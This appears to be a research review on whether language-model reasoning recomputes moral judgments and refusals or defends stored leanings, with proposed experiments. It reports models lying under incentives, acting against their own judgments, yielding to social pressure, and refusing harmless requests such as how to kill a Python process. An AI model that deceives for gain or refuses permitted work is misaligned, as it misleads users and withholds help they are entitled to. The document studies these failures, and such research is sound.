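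*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking which answer the model would give at each point in its written reasoning. In that study, probes could read relevant intermediate results throughout the reasoning, but the answer the model would give usually became reliably correct only near the end.

Researchers would have to change the facts in a prompt to learn whether an early leaning is stored, then check whether the leaning changes before any reasoning appears. The word "patient" could trigger caution by itself, so some of the added facts should make the request safer, for example that the ventilator is on a repair bench with nobody attached. If the early reading still predicted a warning and only the written reasoning removed it, the leaning would look stored and later corrected. If the early reading changed immediately, the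 network would have taken the new fact into account while processing the prompt.

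## What deliberation does to moral choices

Whether reasoning changes a model's answer matters more to a user than when a leaning first appears. If written reasoning recomputes a moral judgment, a model should sometimes choose differently after reasoning than when it has to answer at once, and the difference should follow from the facts of the case. Researchers have compared immediate and reasoned choices about lies, broken rules, the allocation of scarce kidneys, and games with money. Reasoning often changes the choice, but the change doesn't always follow from the facts.

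### Honesty at a price

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for an analysis that a teammate produced. The employee can correct the manager and lose a raise, or say nothing. The raise varies from $1,000 to $100,000. The team tested six open models and Gemini 3 Flash. To get an immediate answer from the open models, they read the probabilities of options A and B straight after the dilemma, a method called token-forcing. To get a reasoned answer, they had the model write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences first, or reason with no set length.

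About 80% of the immediate answers favoured honesty. Honesty was less likely when it meant a greater loss, so even these answers depended on a fact in the prompt. Reasoning made honesty more likely across the model families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect, although a little reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash about as much as a lot. Deliberation seems to have the opposite effect on people. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which time pressure made people more honest.

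Reasoning may give the model arguments for honesty, but Yuan and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict Gemma 3 27B's choice from its reasoning, cut off just before the text revealed the decision. Half of the samples ended in honesty and half in deception. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, a figure they treat as chance.

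The comparison with chance is misleading because the raters predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive samples but only 3% of the honest ones. When they predicted deception, they were right about 95% of the time. They could therefore infer a good deal about the choice from the text, though they expected nearly half of the deceptive samples to end honestly. In a second version, the team kept the first 1,000 words of each sample. Accuracy on deceptive samples then ranged from 70% to 81% across three models, but some of these extracts revealed the decision.

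### Why deceptive answers flip more often

Yuan and colleagues think deliberation favors honest answers because they are more stable than deceptive ones. They disturbed the models' answers by paraphrasing the dilemma, sampling new reasoning, and adding small random noise to the activations during reasoning. Each disturbance reversed deceptive answers far more often than honest ones. They infer that honest answers occupy large, stable regions of a model's internal space and deceptive answers occupy small, unstable ones, so a model that moves through this space as it deliberates tends to end up in the honest part.

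In theories of habit, the quick response is the default, and deliberation replaces it when the situation requires a different one, as happened when people in the forced-response test had more time. Yuan and colleagues instead interpret a quick deceptive answer as the exception, and think reasoning brings the model back to its default. If they are right, the chain-of-thought mapping reverses the two controllers in these cases, because the reasoned answer is the stored one.

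But the difference in flip rates doesn't require special regions. Suppose each dilemma has a margin, which is positive when the model leans towards honesty, and the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The model then answers 84 of 100 dilemmas honestly. Shifting every margin by 1 towards honesty would reverse 58% of the deceptive answers, while shifting every margin by 1 towards deception would reverse only 18% of the honest ones. Deceptive answers flip more easily in this example because their margins tend to be closer to zero.

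Higher flip rates also don't explain why honesty rises. In the example, 18% of 84 honest answers (about 15) is more than 58% of 16 deceptive ones (about 9), so random shifts in both directions would make the model slightly less honest. If 80% of answers start out honest, deceptive answers have to flip more than four times as often as honest ones before honesty increases. Something must therefore push answers toward honesty. The request to deliberate may be part of it, because in the cases where reasoning changed the answer, the request alone often made it honest before the model had written any reasoning. Reasoning also weakened the model's tendency to pick the last option, and honesty rose most when that option was the deceptive one.

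The team tested for the regions more directly by taking the activations at the end of two reasoning samples that led to the same option and gradually blending one into the other. If every blend along this path gives the same answer, the two samples probably belong to one connected region. Honest answers passed this test on every path in the four models with published results. Deceptive answers passed on 84% of paths in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Olmo 3 7B, but on every path in Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. So the regions may be real in some models, but honesty also rose in the others.

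Reasoning also changed choices from dishonest to honest on different dilemmas in different models. The overlap between two models (the number of dilemmas where both changed, divided by the number where at least one did) averaged only 0.17. If reasoning had uncovered arguments that settled particular dilemmas, we would expect more overlap. The low figure fits the stability account, but it also fits a threshold explanation, because different dilemmas may be close calls for different models.

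### Thinking mode in larger models

Thinking changed few verdicts in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which tested five larger models on 100 moral questions. Each model answered every question three times with its thinking mode off or at its lowest setting ("instant") and three times with it on. Thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Agreement among the five models was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 with thinking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

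In all, about 25 verdicts changed, and only four of those changes seem to come from the 79 questions on which the models had agreed in instant mode. The rest came from 21 disputed questions, which included versions of the footbridge dilemma and whether torture is acceptable when a bomb is about to go off. The threshold account predicts this pattern if disputed questions lie near the threshold.

On the disputed questions, an average of 6.7 out of 10 pairs of models agreed after reasoning, up from 5.4 in instant mode. This is only weak evidence that reasoning leads models to the same conclusion. Madur selected these questions because the models disagreed about them in instant mode, so a second measurement of any kind would probably have found somewhat more agreement. The increase would also not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

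The models' answers also included an ethical framework for each verdict, such as utilitarianism. Thinking changed the framework on 9% to 19% of questions, more often than it changed the verdict. Much of this difference could be noise, because the framework also varied between repeated runs in the same mode on 4% to 22% of questions, while the verdict varied on at most 7%. The difference may not show, then, that models keep their verdicts and change the reasons.

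The amount of "thinking" varied widely between models. Claude used 33 tokens of reasoning on average and Qwen used 2,639, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it barely reasoned.

Comparisons can also go wrong when the model reasons in an answer that is meant to be immediate. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. When told to show no working, 29 open models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 points from reasoning when the researchers only asked for a direct answer, but 16.0 points when they began the answer for it and cut it off after a few words. Token-forcing avoids this problem, and Madur's format reduces it by asking for the verdict before the explanation.

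### Acting against its own judgment

Language models sometimes judge an action to be wrong and then choose it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this with 248 scenarios in which lying, breaking a rule or treating someone unfairly brings an advantage. In one, Dana works in the office of a hospital that will receive a bonus if its average emergency wait is below 30 minutes. The bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The true average is 38 minutes. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct responded as an observer, it consistently answered that Dana should report 38. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

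Reblitz-Richardson focused on 136 scenarios in which the model's actions were mixed or clearly went against its judgment. The model usually chose the option it had judged to be wrong in 19% of those that could be scored, compared with 10% when the same scenarios contained no incentive.

Part of this gap arises because the model reasoned before judging but had to choose an action immediately, by giving a single letter. When both answers were single letters, across 586 scenarios, the incentive widened the gap by only 1.8 percentage points in OLMo and 2.8 points in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B. Whether a model's actions contradict its judgments therefore depends partly on post-training.

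Reblitz-Richardson then let OLMo and Llama write up to 512 tokens before acting. In one condition, the models reasoned about what was at stake. In the other, a filler control of equal length, they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Compared with the restatement, reasoning lowered the probability of the violating option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo and 35.0 points in Llama. The two figures aren't comparable, because OLMo reached the token limit in 92% of runs and Llama in 10%. The effect remained when Reblitz-Richardson cut the restatements short in the same way.

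The control shows that the content of the reasoning matters, because both conditions gave the model the same amount of text in which to compute and review the facts. This counts against the simplest version of the stability account, in which writing at length is enough to return a model to its default. Length may still have an effect, but testing that would require comparing the restatement with an immediate answer.

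It also doesn't show that the models weighed consequences. In OLMo, adding a sentence naming the relevant norm to the restatement produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise (18% to 64%). Reasoning also reduced violations by about the same proportion whether or not the scenario contained an incentive. In OLMo, the probability of a violation after reasoning was 72% of its level after the restatement when there was an incentive, and 73% when there was none. In Llama, it was 30% and 32%. If the models had recognised the incentive as a bad reason and discounted it, the proportional reduction should have been larger where there was an incentive. The near-equal figures fit a general shift towards following norms better, although the data can't rule out a modest extra effect on the incentive.

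### When reasoning pulls answers off course

Reasoning had the opposite effect in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. Models rated whether advice to a user with a particular problem should encourage each of ten values, such as security or achievement. They also wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. GPT-4o's advice scored 0.45 for agreement with its ratings when it replied directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first, where random labels would score about 0.3. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B also did worse after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better.

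GPT-4o's reasoning evidently had limited influence on its advice. The model often mentioned power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of the advice. When other models corrected the reasoning, the score rose to only 0.44, compared with 0.58 when they corrected the finished advice.

This result may not conflict with the hospital study, because the two used different standards. Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's actions with judgments it had reached by reasoning, and reasoning brought the actions closer to those judgments. The value ratings came from a task without the four reasoning steps, and the direct advice was closer to those ratings. In both studies, then, answers agreed better when the model had produced them in similar ways. A model may also have good reasons to consider a user's desire for power and then leave it out of the advice. The direct advice was free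 text, so it could also have contained reasoning.

Values inferred from short and long answers can differ even when neither answer involves a separate reasoning step. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had models from five small families choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The models also wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, beginning with the values they preferred most. The values implied by the choices correlated only weakly with those implied by the order of the arguments, and post-training improved the match only modestly. The mismatch may come from the difference between choosing an action and ranking arguments, rather than from length. But lists of 5 arguments also matched the longer lists less well than the longer lists matched each other.

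Reasoning can also make a model more likely to yield to social pressure. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models moral questions with two options, then asked again with a claim that experts or most people favoured one of them. When the claim favoured the option the benchmark counts as wrong, models that had first given the benchmark's answer switched 37.1% of the time without reasoning and 50.7% with it. When the claim favoured the benchmark's answer, models that had first given the other one switched at almost the same rates (36.8% and 51.0%).

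The models' original answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. The labels are therefore a poor guide to what the models would have judged right, and there was no reason to expect the models to favour them under pressure. This weakens Kim and Flanigan's conclusion that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure. Much of the average increase in how often models gave in after reasoning also comes from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which went from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without it, the average rises only from 40.4% to 45.7%, with five models giving in more often after reasoning and three less often.

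In 82% of 250 moral cases in which a model reasoned and then gave in to a claim, the claim had shaped the reasoning. In another 16%, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer, but the model gave the other one.

### Three accounts of why reasoning changes an answer

A changed answer could come from a new evaluation, a return to a stable default, or a justification of an earlier leaning. These accounts make different predictions:

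| Account | What the reasoning does | If a relevant fact changes | If the model restates the case instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evaluation | Works out what follows from the facts and rules | The reasoned answer changes to fit | The effect disappears |
| Return to a stable default | Moves the model towards its usual response | The reasoned answer stays the same, unless the fact cues another default | Some of the effect may remain |
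| Justification | Builds a case for an existing leaning | The answer changes only if the leaning does | The answer stays with the leaning |

Some of what models write is justification. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), eight models judged personal conflicts while reasoning in either English or Chinese. The verdicts differed 14% of the time even in the quarter of cases where the English and Chinese reasoning were most alike, so similar reasoning can accompany opposite verdicts. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that models generally gave more weight to an opinion when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer. A leaning that a model has already written down might gain influence in the same way.

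Reasoning about the stakes made Llama much less likely to choose the violating option than restating the case did. If reasoning only defended existing leanings, it would rarely change an answer, so a defender of the justification account has to explain what changed Llama's leaning.

Economic games provide the clearest support for new evaluation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), four players each decided whether to put their money into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player who puts in $100 gets only $50 of it back, so each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% after 15 steps of reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that o1-mini gave the selfish calculation as its reason, writing that "contributing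 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The move towards selfishness shows that reasoning doesn't always lead to the kinder answer. The evidence that the models evaluated their options afresh is weaker than it looks, though. In one published trial, GPT-4o's reasoning plan ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", so the plan may have supplied the goal. The game is also famous, so a model could recall the textbook answer without working it out. These were early 2025 models, and the effect was already small in one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99% of trials without extended thinking and 93% with it.

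*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of allocating scarce kidneys, fits the default account better. It describes two patients who need the same transplant, one of whom has harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. Most people give the kidney to the other patient. Models hold the drinker about as responsible for drinking as people do, but prefer to allocate the kidney at random. Seven of the models answered both with and without thinking. In most model families, thinking raised the ratings of responsibility but, if anything, made random allocation more common. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment. But a model could also arrive at random allocation by reasoning from the principle that blame should not affect medical care, so the result doesn't show whether the commitment is stored or recomputed.

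Reblitz-Richardson's final experiment uses 264 further scenarios in which following a rule conflicts with preventing harm. Waiting for a required written approval would let an imminent loss fall on someone who was not present. The model could follow the rule, contact the approver (which would not prevent the loss in time), or openly bypass the rule and prevent the loss. Reasoning reduced the rate of bypassing the rule by 7.6 percentage points in OLMo and 5.0 points in Llama, whereas it should have increased that rate if it worked mainly by weighing consequences. GPT-OSS-20B bypassed the rule in 54% of cases when it had to answer at once and in 25% after reasoning. It switched directly between following and bypassing the rule in 44 cases, and 42 of those switches were towards following it.

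OLMo and GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards following the rule about as strongly as they had when the rule protected people. This is consistent with a stored preference for following rules that reasoning strengthens. Llama shifted mainly towards contacting the approver, and its effect was about a seventh as large as before. The harm to the third party may have partly offset the tendency to follow the rule, although the two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways.

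For honesty and written rules, the default account currently fits the evidence best, but fresh evaluation has not been ruled out. Every prompt in the final experiment included the approval rule, so a model that gives great weight to written rules could have followed it after evaluating the case afresh.

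## Experiments that would separate stored from recomputed evaluations

If every prompt contains the same rule, an experimenter can't tell whether a model weighed the case or only responded to the rule. The experimenter has to change either the rule or the facts and keep everything else the same. Researchers have already run parts of several such experiments, often for other purposes.

### A devaluation test for refusals (proposed)

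In the rat experiments, the experimenter devalues the food and checks whether the rat stops pressing the lever. A language model's refusal is supposed to prevent harm, so an experimenter can devalue it by stating a fact that removes the harm. The model should then stop refusing if it recomputes the value of refusing, and keep refusing if that value is stored.

The experimenter should vary the wording at the same time, to compare the two effects in the same request. Suppose a user asks how to end a Python program on a hospital computer. The user writes either "stop" or "kill". The user also says either that the patient has moved to another ventilator or that the patient is still connected to the ventilator this program controls. Both versions mention a patient and a ventilator, so a reaction to those words alone can't produce a difference. Any reply that withholds the command counts as a refusal.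 These refusal rates are invented:

| Wording | Patient | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Moved | 10% | 5% |
| "Stop" | Still connected | 30% | 80% |
| "Kill" | Moved | 50% | 10% |
| "Kill" | Still connected | 80% | 90% |

The wording effect is the average change from "stop" to "kill" with the patient's situation held fixed, and the consequence effect is the average change from "moved" to "still connected" with the wording held fixed. For immediate answers, the wording effect is 45 percentage points (the average of 40 and 50) and the consequence effect is 25. After reasoning, the wording effect is 7.5 points and the consequence effect is 77.5.

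The comparison should again use margins, which can be calculated from refusal rates:

margin = ln(share refused ÷ share not refused)

On this scale, the wording effect is 2.22 for immediate answers and 0.78 after reasoning. The consequence effect is 1.37 for immediate answers and 4.36 after reasoning. A single number can summarize the balance:

consequence share = consequence effect ÷ (consequence effect + wording effect)

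The share rises from 0.38 to 0.85. It would be near 0 if the response to the wording were purely stored, and near 1 if the judgment were purely recomputed. Under a single threshold, the share would be the same in both columns, but under arbitration it would change. The share also depends on how alarming the word is and how serious the fact is, so it isn't the arbitration weight, and only changes in it between conditions are informative.

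The same design works for rules. An employer's instructions could allow staff to end any job on the server, or require them to ask the job's owner first.

Each prompt also needs controls. One version should add an irrelevant fact, such as the ventilator's colour, to measure the effect of any extra sentence. Another should add a rule that doesn't apply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) used the second kind of control with questions about images, changing the instruction about when to refuse while keeping the image and question the same. One instruction asked for a refusal if the image did not show enough to answer. Another asked for refusals only of harmful requests. Every question was harmless, so any safety refusal under that instruction was a side effect of it.

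Choosing prompts because a model refused them can also mislead experimenters. Some of those prompts would be answered on the next run by chance, and the new fact would seem to have changed the model's response. Jordan checked for this when replacing requests for usable material with requests for explanations. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 of the 265 rewritten prompts should have been answered every time, but 263 were. Experimenters can avoid the problem by using one set of runs to choose prompts and another to measure the effect.

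### Changing the rules (run)

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, compared a change of wording with a change of rule, although they measured verdicts instead of refusals. Five language models judged whether a software agent had behaved safely under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning changed at most 7.6 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt, averaged over three kinds of rewriting. For the largest model, GPT-5.6-sol, the lenient policy changed 59% of verdicts, and the equivalent rewrites changed no more than reruns did.

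Weng and colleagues conclude that models react to the two kinds of change with comparable strength, but by these figures the change of rule had several times the effect. The result doesn't show that the models recomputed their judgments. A lenient policy pushes every case in the same direction, so a model could produce the same result by lowering its threshold for every case, without checking any of them against the rule.

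In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models judge users' requests in four languages under two new definitions of safety. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, so a model could not follow it just by becoming stricter or more lenient overall. The other was simply stricter, and counted even neutral information about sensitive topics as unsafe. On average, the new definitions changed about 5% of verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Under the standard definition, the models were about as accurate without the definition in the prompt as with it.

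Most of the models correctly applied a rule that only ball sports are unsafe, so they were not simply bad at following unusual rules. The Claude models and a small model, Tiny Aya, still misjudged 15% to 45% of dangerous texts that did not mention sport. When the team replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the models followed the changed definitions more than twice as well.

Changing the labels left the requests and categories the same, so the models could apply the new rule but often didn't when the answer was a safety verdict. This is good evidence that a trained response can override a stated rule. Another explanation is that a model may interpret "unsafe" in its ordinary sense and treat a definition that calls all self-harm content safe as a mistake.

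It isn't clear why the lenient policy changed so many more verdicts than these definitions did. Half of the cases that Weng and colleagues sampled from their main benchmark were ambiguous, and verdicts on ambiguous cases change easily.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) measured refusals directly, using 1,290 requests for help with evading a rule, all generated by a language model. Some of the rules were sound. Others were illegitimate, unjust or unfairly applied, or had a justified exception. In one request, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. Across 18 configurations, models helped with 4.2% of the requests to evade sound rules and 24.6% of the others. When helping required no dangerous knowledge, the difference was 33 percentage points.

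The models' refusals therefore depended partly on whether the rule deserved to be followed, but most refusals remained when it did not. More than half of the remaining refusals discussed what was wrong with the rule. That share is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the automated judge overcounted such discussion. Even so, the models often seem to have recognized the problem and refused anyway.

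This doesn't prove that the refusal is stored. A model could agree that a rule is unjust and still judge that breaking it would put the user in danger. Pattison and colleagues also wrote the requests separately, so the sound and defective rules differ in more than their merits.

Their data show why margins matter. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade defective rules and 33.5% of requests to evade sound ones. This 24.5-point difference is larger than the overall difference of 20 points, but on the margin scale Grok's difference is smaller, at 1.0 compared with 2.0 overall. As Pattison and colleagues conclude, Grok was more permissive, not better at telling the rules apart.

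*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 150 groups of four requests. Each group combined a risky-sounding or innocent-sounding background sentence with a question that would be harmful or harmless to answer. The models refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless questions with risky-sounding backgrounds. The main results don't include refusal rates for harmless questions with innocent-sounding backgrounds, so we can't calculate from them how much the risky wording affected refusals.

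Wu and colleagues also tried telling models to focus on consequences. On a separate set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.0% of them when told to focus on consequences, 45.7% when given a general instruction to be safe, and 65.6% when given neither instruction. Mistral-7B's answer rates followed the same order. Telling these models to consider consequences made them more cautious, even about harmless requests.

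### Training for longer before the rule changes (proposed)

Schulz and Scheuber designed their proposed experiment to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. They also knew less than other participants about which response earned which outcome. Their habits may have been too strong, or their goal-directed control too weak. For an artificial agent that keeps responding in the same way, the two explanations predict:

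| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of what each response earns | Silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess habit | Responding persists only after long training | Intact | The agent stops responding |
| Goal-directed deficit | Responding persists after short and long training alike | Impaired | The agent keeps responding |

Schulz and Scheuber would use a "told copy" to check whether a language model is only reproducing what it has read about habits. The told copy is an identical model that reads a description of the training but does not go through it. If it behaves in the same way as the trained model, the experiment can't show that the training made the difference. Researchers must first check on another task that the copy can use such a description. Silencing doesn't require a told copy, because it leaves the prompt the same.

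The design can be adapted to refusals. An experimenter could train identical copies of a small model to refuse to quote prices for parts with blue labels, on the grounds that the supplier is recalling them. Some copies would see a few hundred examples and others tens of thousands, with neutral text added so that every copy got the same total amount of training. The prompt would then say that the recall is over, and the experimenter would count, without giving feedback, how often each copy still refused. In a separate conversation, the experimenter would ask each copy why blue-label parts had been off limits, to check that it had not forgotten the reason.

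The habit account predicts that the refusal margin will change less when the recall ends in copies that were trained for longer. Finding only that these copies refuse more often afterwards would prove little, because they may have started further from the threshold. Suppose a briefly trained copy refuses 95% of requests before the recall ends and 5% afterwards. Its margin has fallen from 2.9 to −2.9, a change of about 5.9. A copy trained for longer might start at 99.9%, a margin of 6.9. If the announcement that the recall has ended lowers its margin by the same amount, to about 1.0, it will still refuse 73% of requests.

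Rats that worked for two foods stayed sensitive to devaluation, so the experimenter could train a model with several rules to test whether it stays sensitive too. The experimenter could also train some copies of the model on written refusals and reward others for refusing, to test whether repetition alone is enough to produce stored evaluations.

In a related experiment, Schulz and Scheuber trained sixteen matched pairs of copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment had no told copy and did not involve refusals, but it shows that researchers can control a model's history this closely.

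### Forcing answers at different depths (run in part)

Yuan and colleagues ran part of this test in their study of honesty. When the immediate and reasoned answers differed, they also forced an answer after every sentence, and found that unbroken runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones. They did not compare the effects of wording and facts at each depth.

A fuller test would force answers to all four ventilator prompts after 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 sentences. It resembles the test in which people had to press a key before they were ready. The accounts predict different results:

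| Account | Wording effect as reasoning gets longer | Consequence effect as reasoning gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought mapping | Shrinks | Grows from near zero |
| Single-pass mapping | Can change either way | Already clear at zero sentences |
| Return to a stable default | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Justification of an early leaning | Changes in proportion to the consequence effect | Changes in proportion to the wording effect |

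In a comparison condition, the model should restate the case at the same length without evaluating it. The experimenter also needs several chains of thought for each prompt because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found, the opening sentence can determine the outcome.

The experimenter could also take the reasoning written for the prompt in which the patient has moved and place it after the prompt in which the patient is still connected. If the answer followed the inserted reasoning, that text would be controlling the choice. If the model warned the user anyway, it would be using the facts in the prompt directly.

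Existing comparisons don't suggest that more reasoning reliably makes refusals follow consequences. In Pattison and colleagues' study of rule-breaking, GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7% of requests to evade defective rules with thinking on and 9.9% with it off. In Wu and colleagues' study, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B refused 57% of the harmless questions with risky-sounding backgrounds, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. But the two versions were also trained differently, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

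### Varying uncertainty, stakes and the cost of reasoning (proposed)

If arbitration exists, changing the factors the arbiter responds to should shift the consequence share. This is hard to test because most ways of changing those factors also change the request.

To vary uncertainty, the experimenter could replace "kill" with unfamiliar slang for ending a program. A stored response to an unfamiliar word should be uncertain, so uncertainty-based arbitration predicts that recomputation will gain control. A smaller wording effect would not be enough to show this, because the threshold account also predicts one if training never linked the word strongly to refusal. Arbitration also predicts a larger consequence effect, even though the facts have not changed. In the reverse test, the experimenter would make the facts unclear, for example by saying that the patient has probably been moved. Arbitration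 then predicts a larger wording effect.

Alloula and colleagues found a pattern that looks like the first of these. When they gave models explanations of recent slang and local terms, the models changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words. But an explanation adds more information when a word is unfamiliar, so this pattern could occur without any shift in control.

Raising the stakes is harder. If three patients depend on the ventilator instead of one, or honesty costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the consequences have changed, and a recomputed judgment should change with them. A better design would copy the experiments in which points sometimes counted five times. The model would earn points for handling each request correctly, and a line at the start would give their value. The facts would settle the case in half of the trials and be irrelevant in the other half, where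 careful thought would bring no benefit. The effort theory predicts that higher stakes will make models use the facts more, but only where the facts help. The uncertainty theory predicts no change. Points in a prompt might not affect a language model, so the experimenter would first have to show that they change something, such as how long the model reasons.

The experimenter can vary the penalty for reasoning in the same way, by deducting points for each sentence. If the model wrote less and its consequence share fell, that would support the reasoning-length mapping. The experimenter could then fix the length of the reasoning and vary only the stated penalty. If the share still changed, something other than the amount of text would be affecting it.

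### Changing an internal evaluation (run in part)

An experimenter can also leave the prompt alone and change how the network evaluates it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) did this with two directions in the activations, one taken from refusals due to missing knowledge and the other from refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In a matched pair of prompts, the part specific to the knowledge direction made the explanation focus more on what the model could not know, while the part specific to the safety direction made it focus more on safety. Changing the internal state can therefore change both the refusal and the reason given for it, even when the facts stay the same.

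Wu and colleagues looked for information about consequences inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe on requests where the background and the question were both risky or both harmless, then tested it on requests where one was risky and the other harmless. In the middle layers, the probe identified the risky questions almost perfectly, regardless of the background. The model's answers did not always reflect this information. However, the risky and harmless questions used different words, so the probe may have detected dangerous topics even if the network had not computed any consequences.

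The ventilator prompts allow a more precise test. The difference between activations for "kill" and "stop", with the facts held fixed, gives a wording direction. The difference between activations for the two patients, with the wording held fixed, gives a consequence direction. If wording and consequences have separable influences, as the single-pass mapping predicts, removing either direction should reduce only the corresponding effect.

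That result would resemble the findings from rats with brain damage, but it would not establish arbitration, because a single threshold can also have two separate inputs. If steering the model along a direction made one effect larger and the other smaller, and random directions of the same size did not, that would be evidence for an arbiter. The experimenter should also check that the model's unrelated abilities are intact, since Schulz and Scheuber point out that an intervention can simply damage a network.

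A further experiment would test whether reasoning can correct a wrong evaluation. While the model reads that the patient has moved, the experimenter steers it towards treating the request as dangerous. The steering then stops, and the model reasons before it answers. If the model recomputes its evaluation, it should stop treating the request as dangerous, because the prompt still says that nobody is connected to this ventilator. A model that only justifies the steered evaluation should keep refusing. However, Berg and Kaiser found that steering can persist in the cache, which could also explain continued refusal. The experimenter could check by rebuilding the cache from the written text without steering and asking for the answer again.

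### What could produce a false result

The model may not believe the stated fact. In cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused more often when users said they had authorization. It suggests that explaining why a request is legitimate may mark it as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models invented medical evidence that contradicted established knowledge. The evidence often misled the models, and an automated check of 1,600 answers found no refusals. So whether a model accepts a claim seems to depend on the subject and on who makes it. An experimenter can put the fact in a tool's output instead of the user's message, and ask in a separate conversation whether the patient is still connected. Facts that call for more caution should appear as often as facts that call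 for less.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by following any statement without checking whether it applies. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave models a field of information that determined the right action, then replaced it with the same field from a different event. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field in 96% of cases. A model like this would pass a simple devaluation test, so the ventilator experiment should include prompts in which a patient on another ward has moved, which shouldn't affect the answer.

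A model may also recognize the test. Wu and colleagues use "How to kill a Python process?" as an example of a harmless question that models often refuse, and published examples like this can end up in training text. New requests are less likely to be recognized. Before the experiment, the experimenter could check whether outside models can infer the hoped-for result from the prompts. If they can, the model under test may be able to as well.

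A model can fail to apply a new rule because it treats the rule as part of another situation, as happened in the simulations by Garrett and colleagues. In a prompt, a new heading, a different speaker or a change of format might cause this mistake. The old and new rules should therefore appear in the same place and style. Some prompts should also include a sentence stating that the new rule applies to the present request.

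Finally, a paraphrase may change the meaning. To a programmer, "kill" can mean forcing a program to quit without saving, while "stop" can mean pausing it, so even the Python example is imperfect. Weng and colleagues had three people compare the original and rewritten policies on six points, including their scope and exceptions, and accepted a pair only if all three agreed on every point. Xue and colleagues graded their rewrites by how closely they followed the original. The closest kept every entity, event and action, the next could drop one, and the loosest could drop any number. If a refusal disappears only in the looser versions, the change in meaning may be responsible.

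### Predicting which answers will follow the facts (proposed)

If stored and recomputed evaluations are a useful distinction, researchers should be able to predict which answers will change with the facts before they change any facts. Four measurements on the original prompt could help:

- the margin, from the probabilities of refusing and complying
- how confidently a probe predicts the answer before any reasoning
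- how much the answer varies between chains of thought
- how far the margin moves after a rewording that keeps the meaning

The quantity to predict is consequence sensitivity, the change in the margin when a decisive fact changes. Any predictor has to beat a baseline built on a single threshold:

P(refuse after the change) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(margin + shift)))

The shift is the average effect of that kind of fact on the same model's margins, estimated from other prompts. If a prompt has a margin of 1 and the fact usually lowers the margin by 3, the baseline predicts a refusal rate of 12%. With a margin of 4, it predicts 73%. So even under the baseline, firm refusals should look insensitive to the facts.

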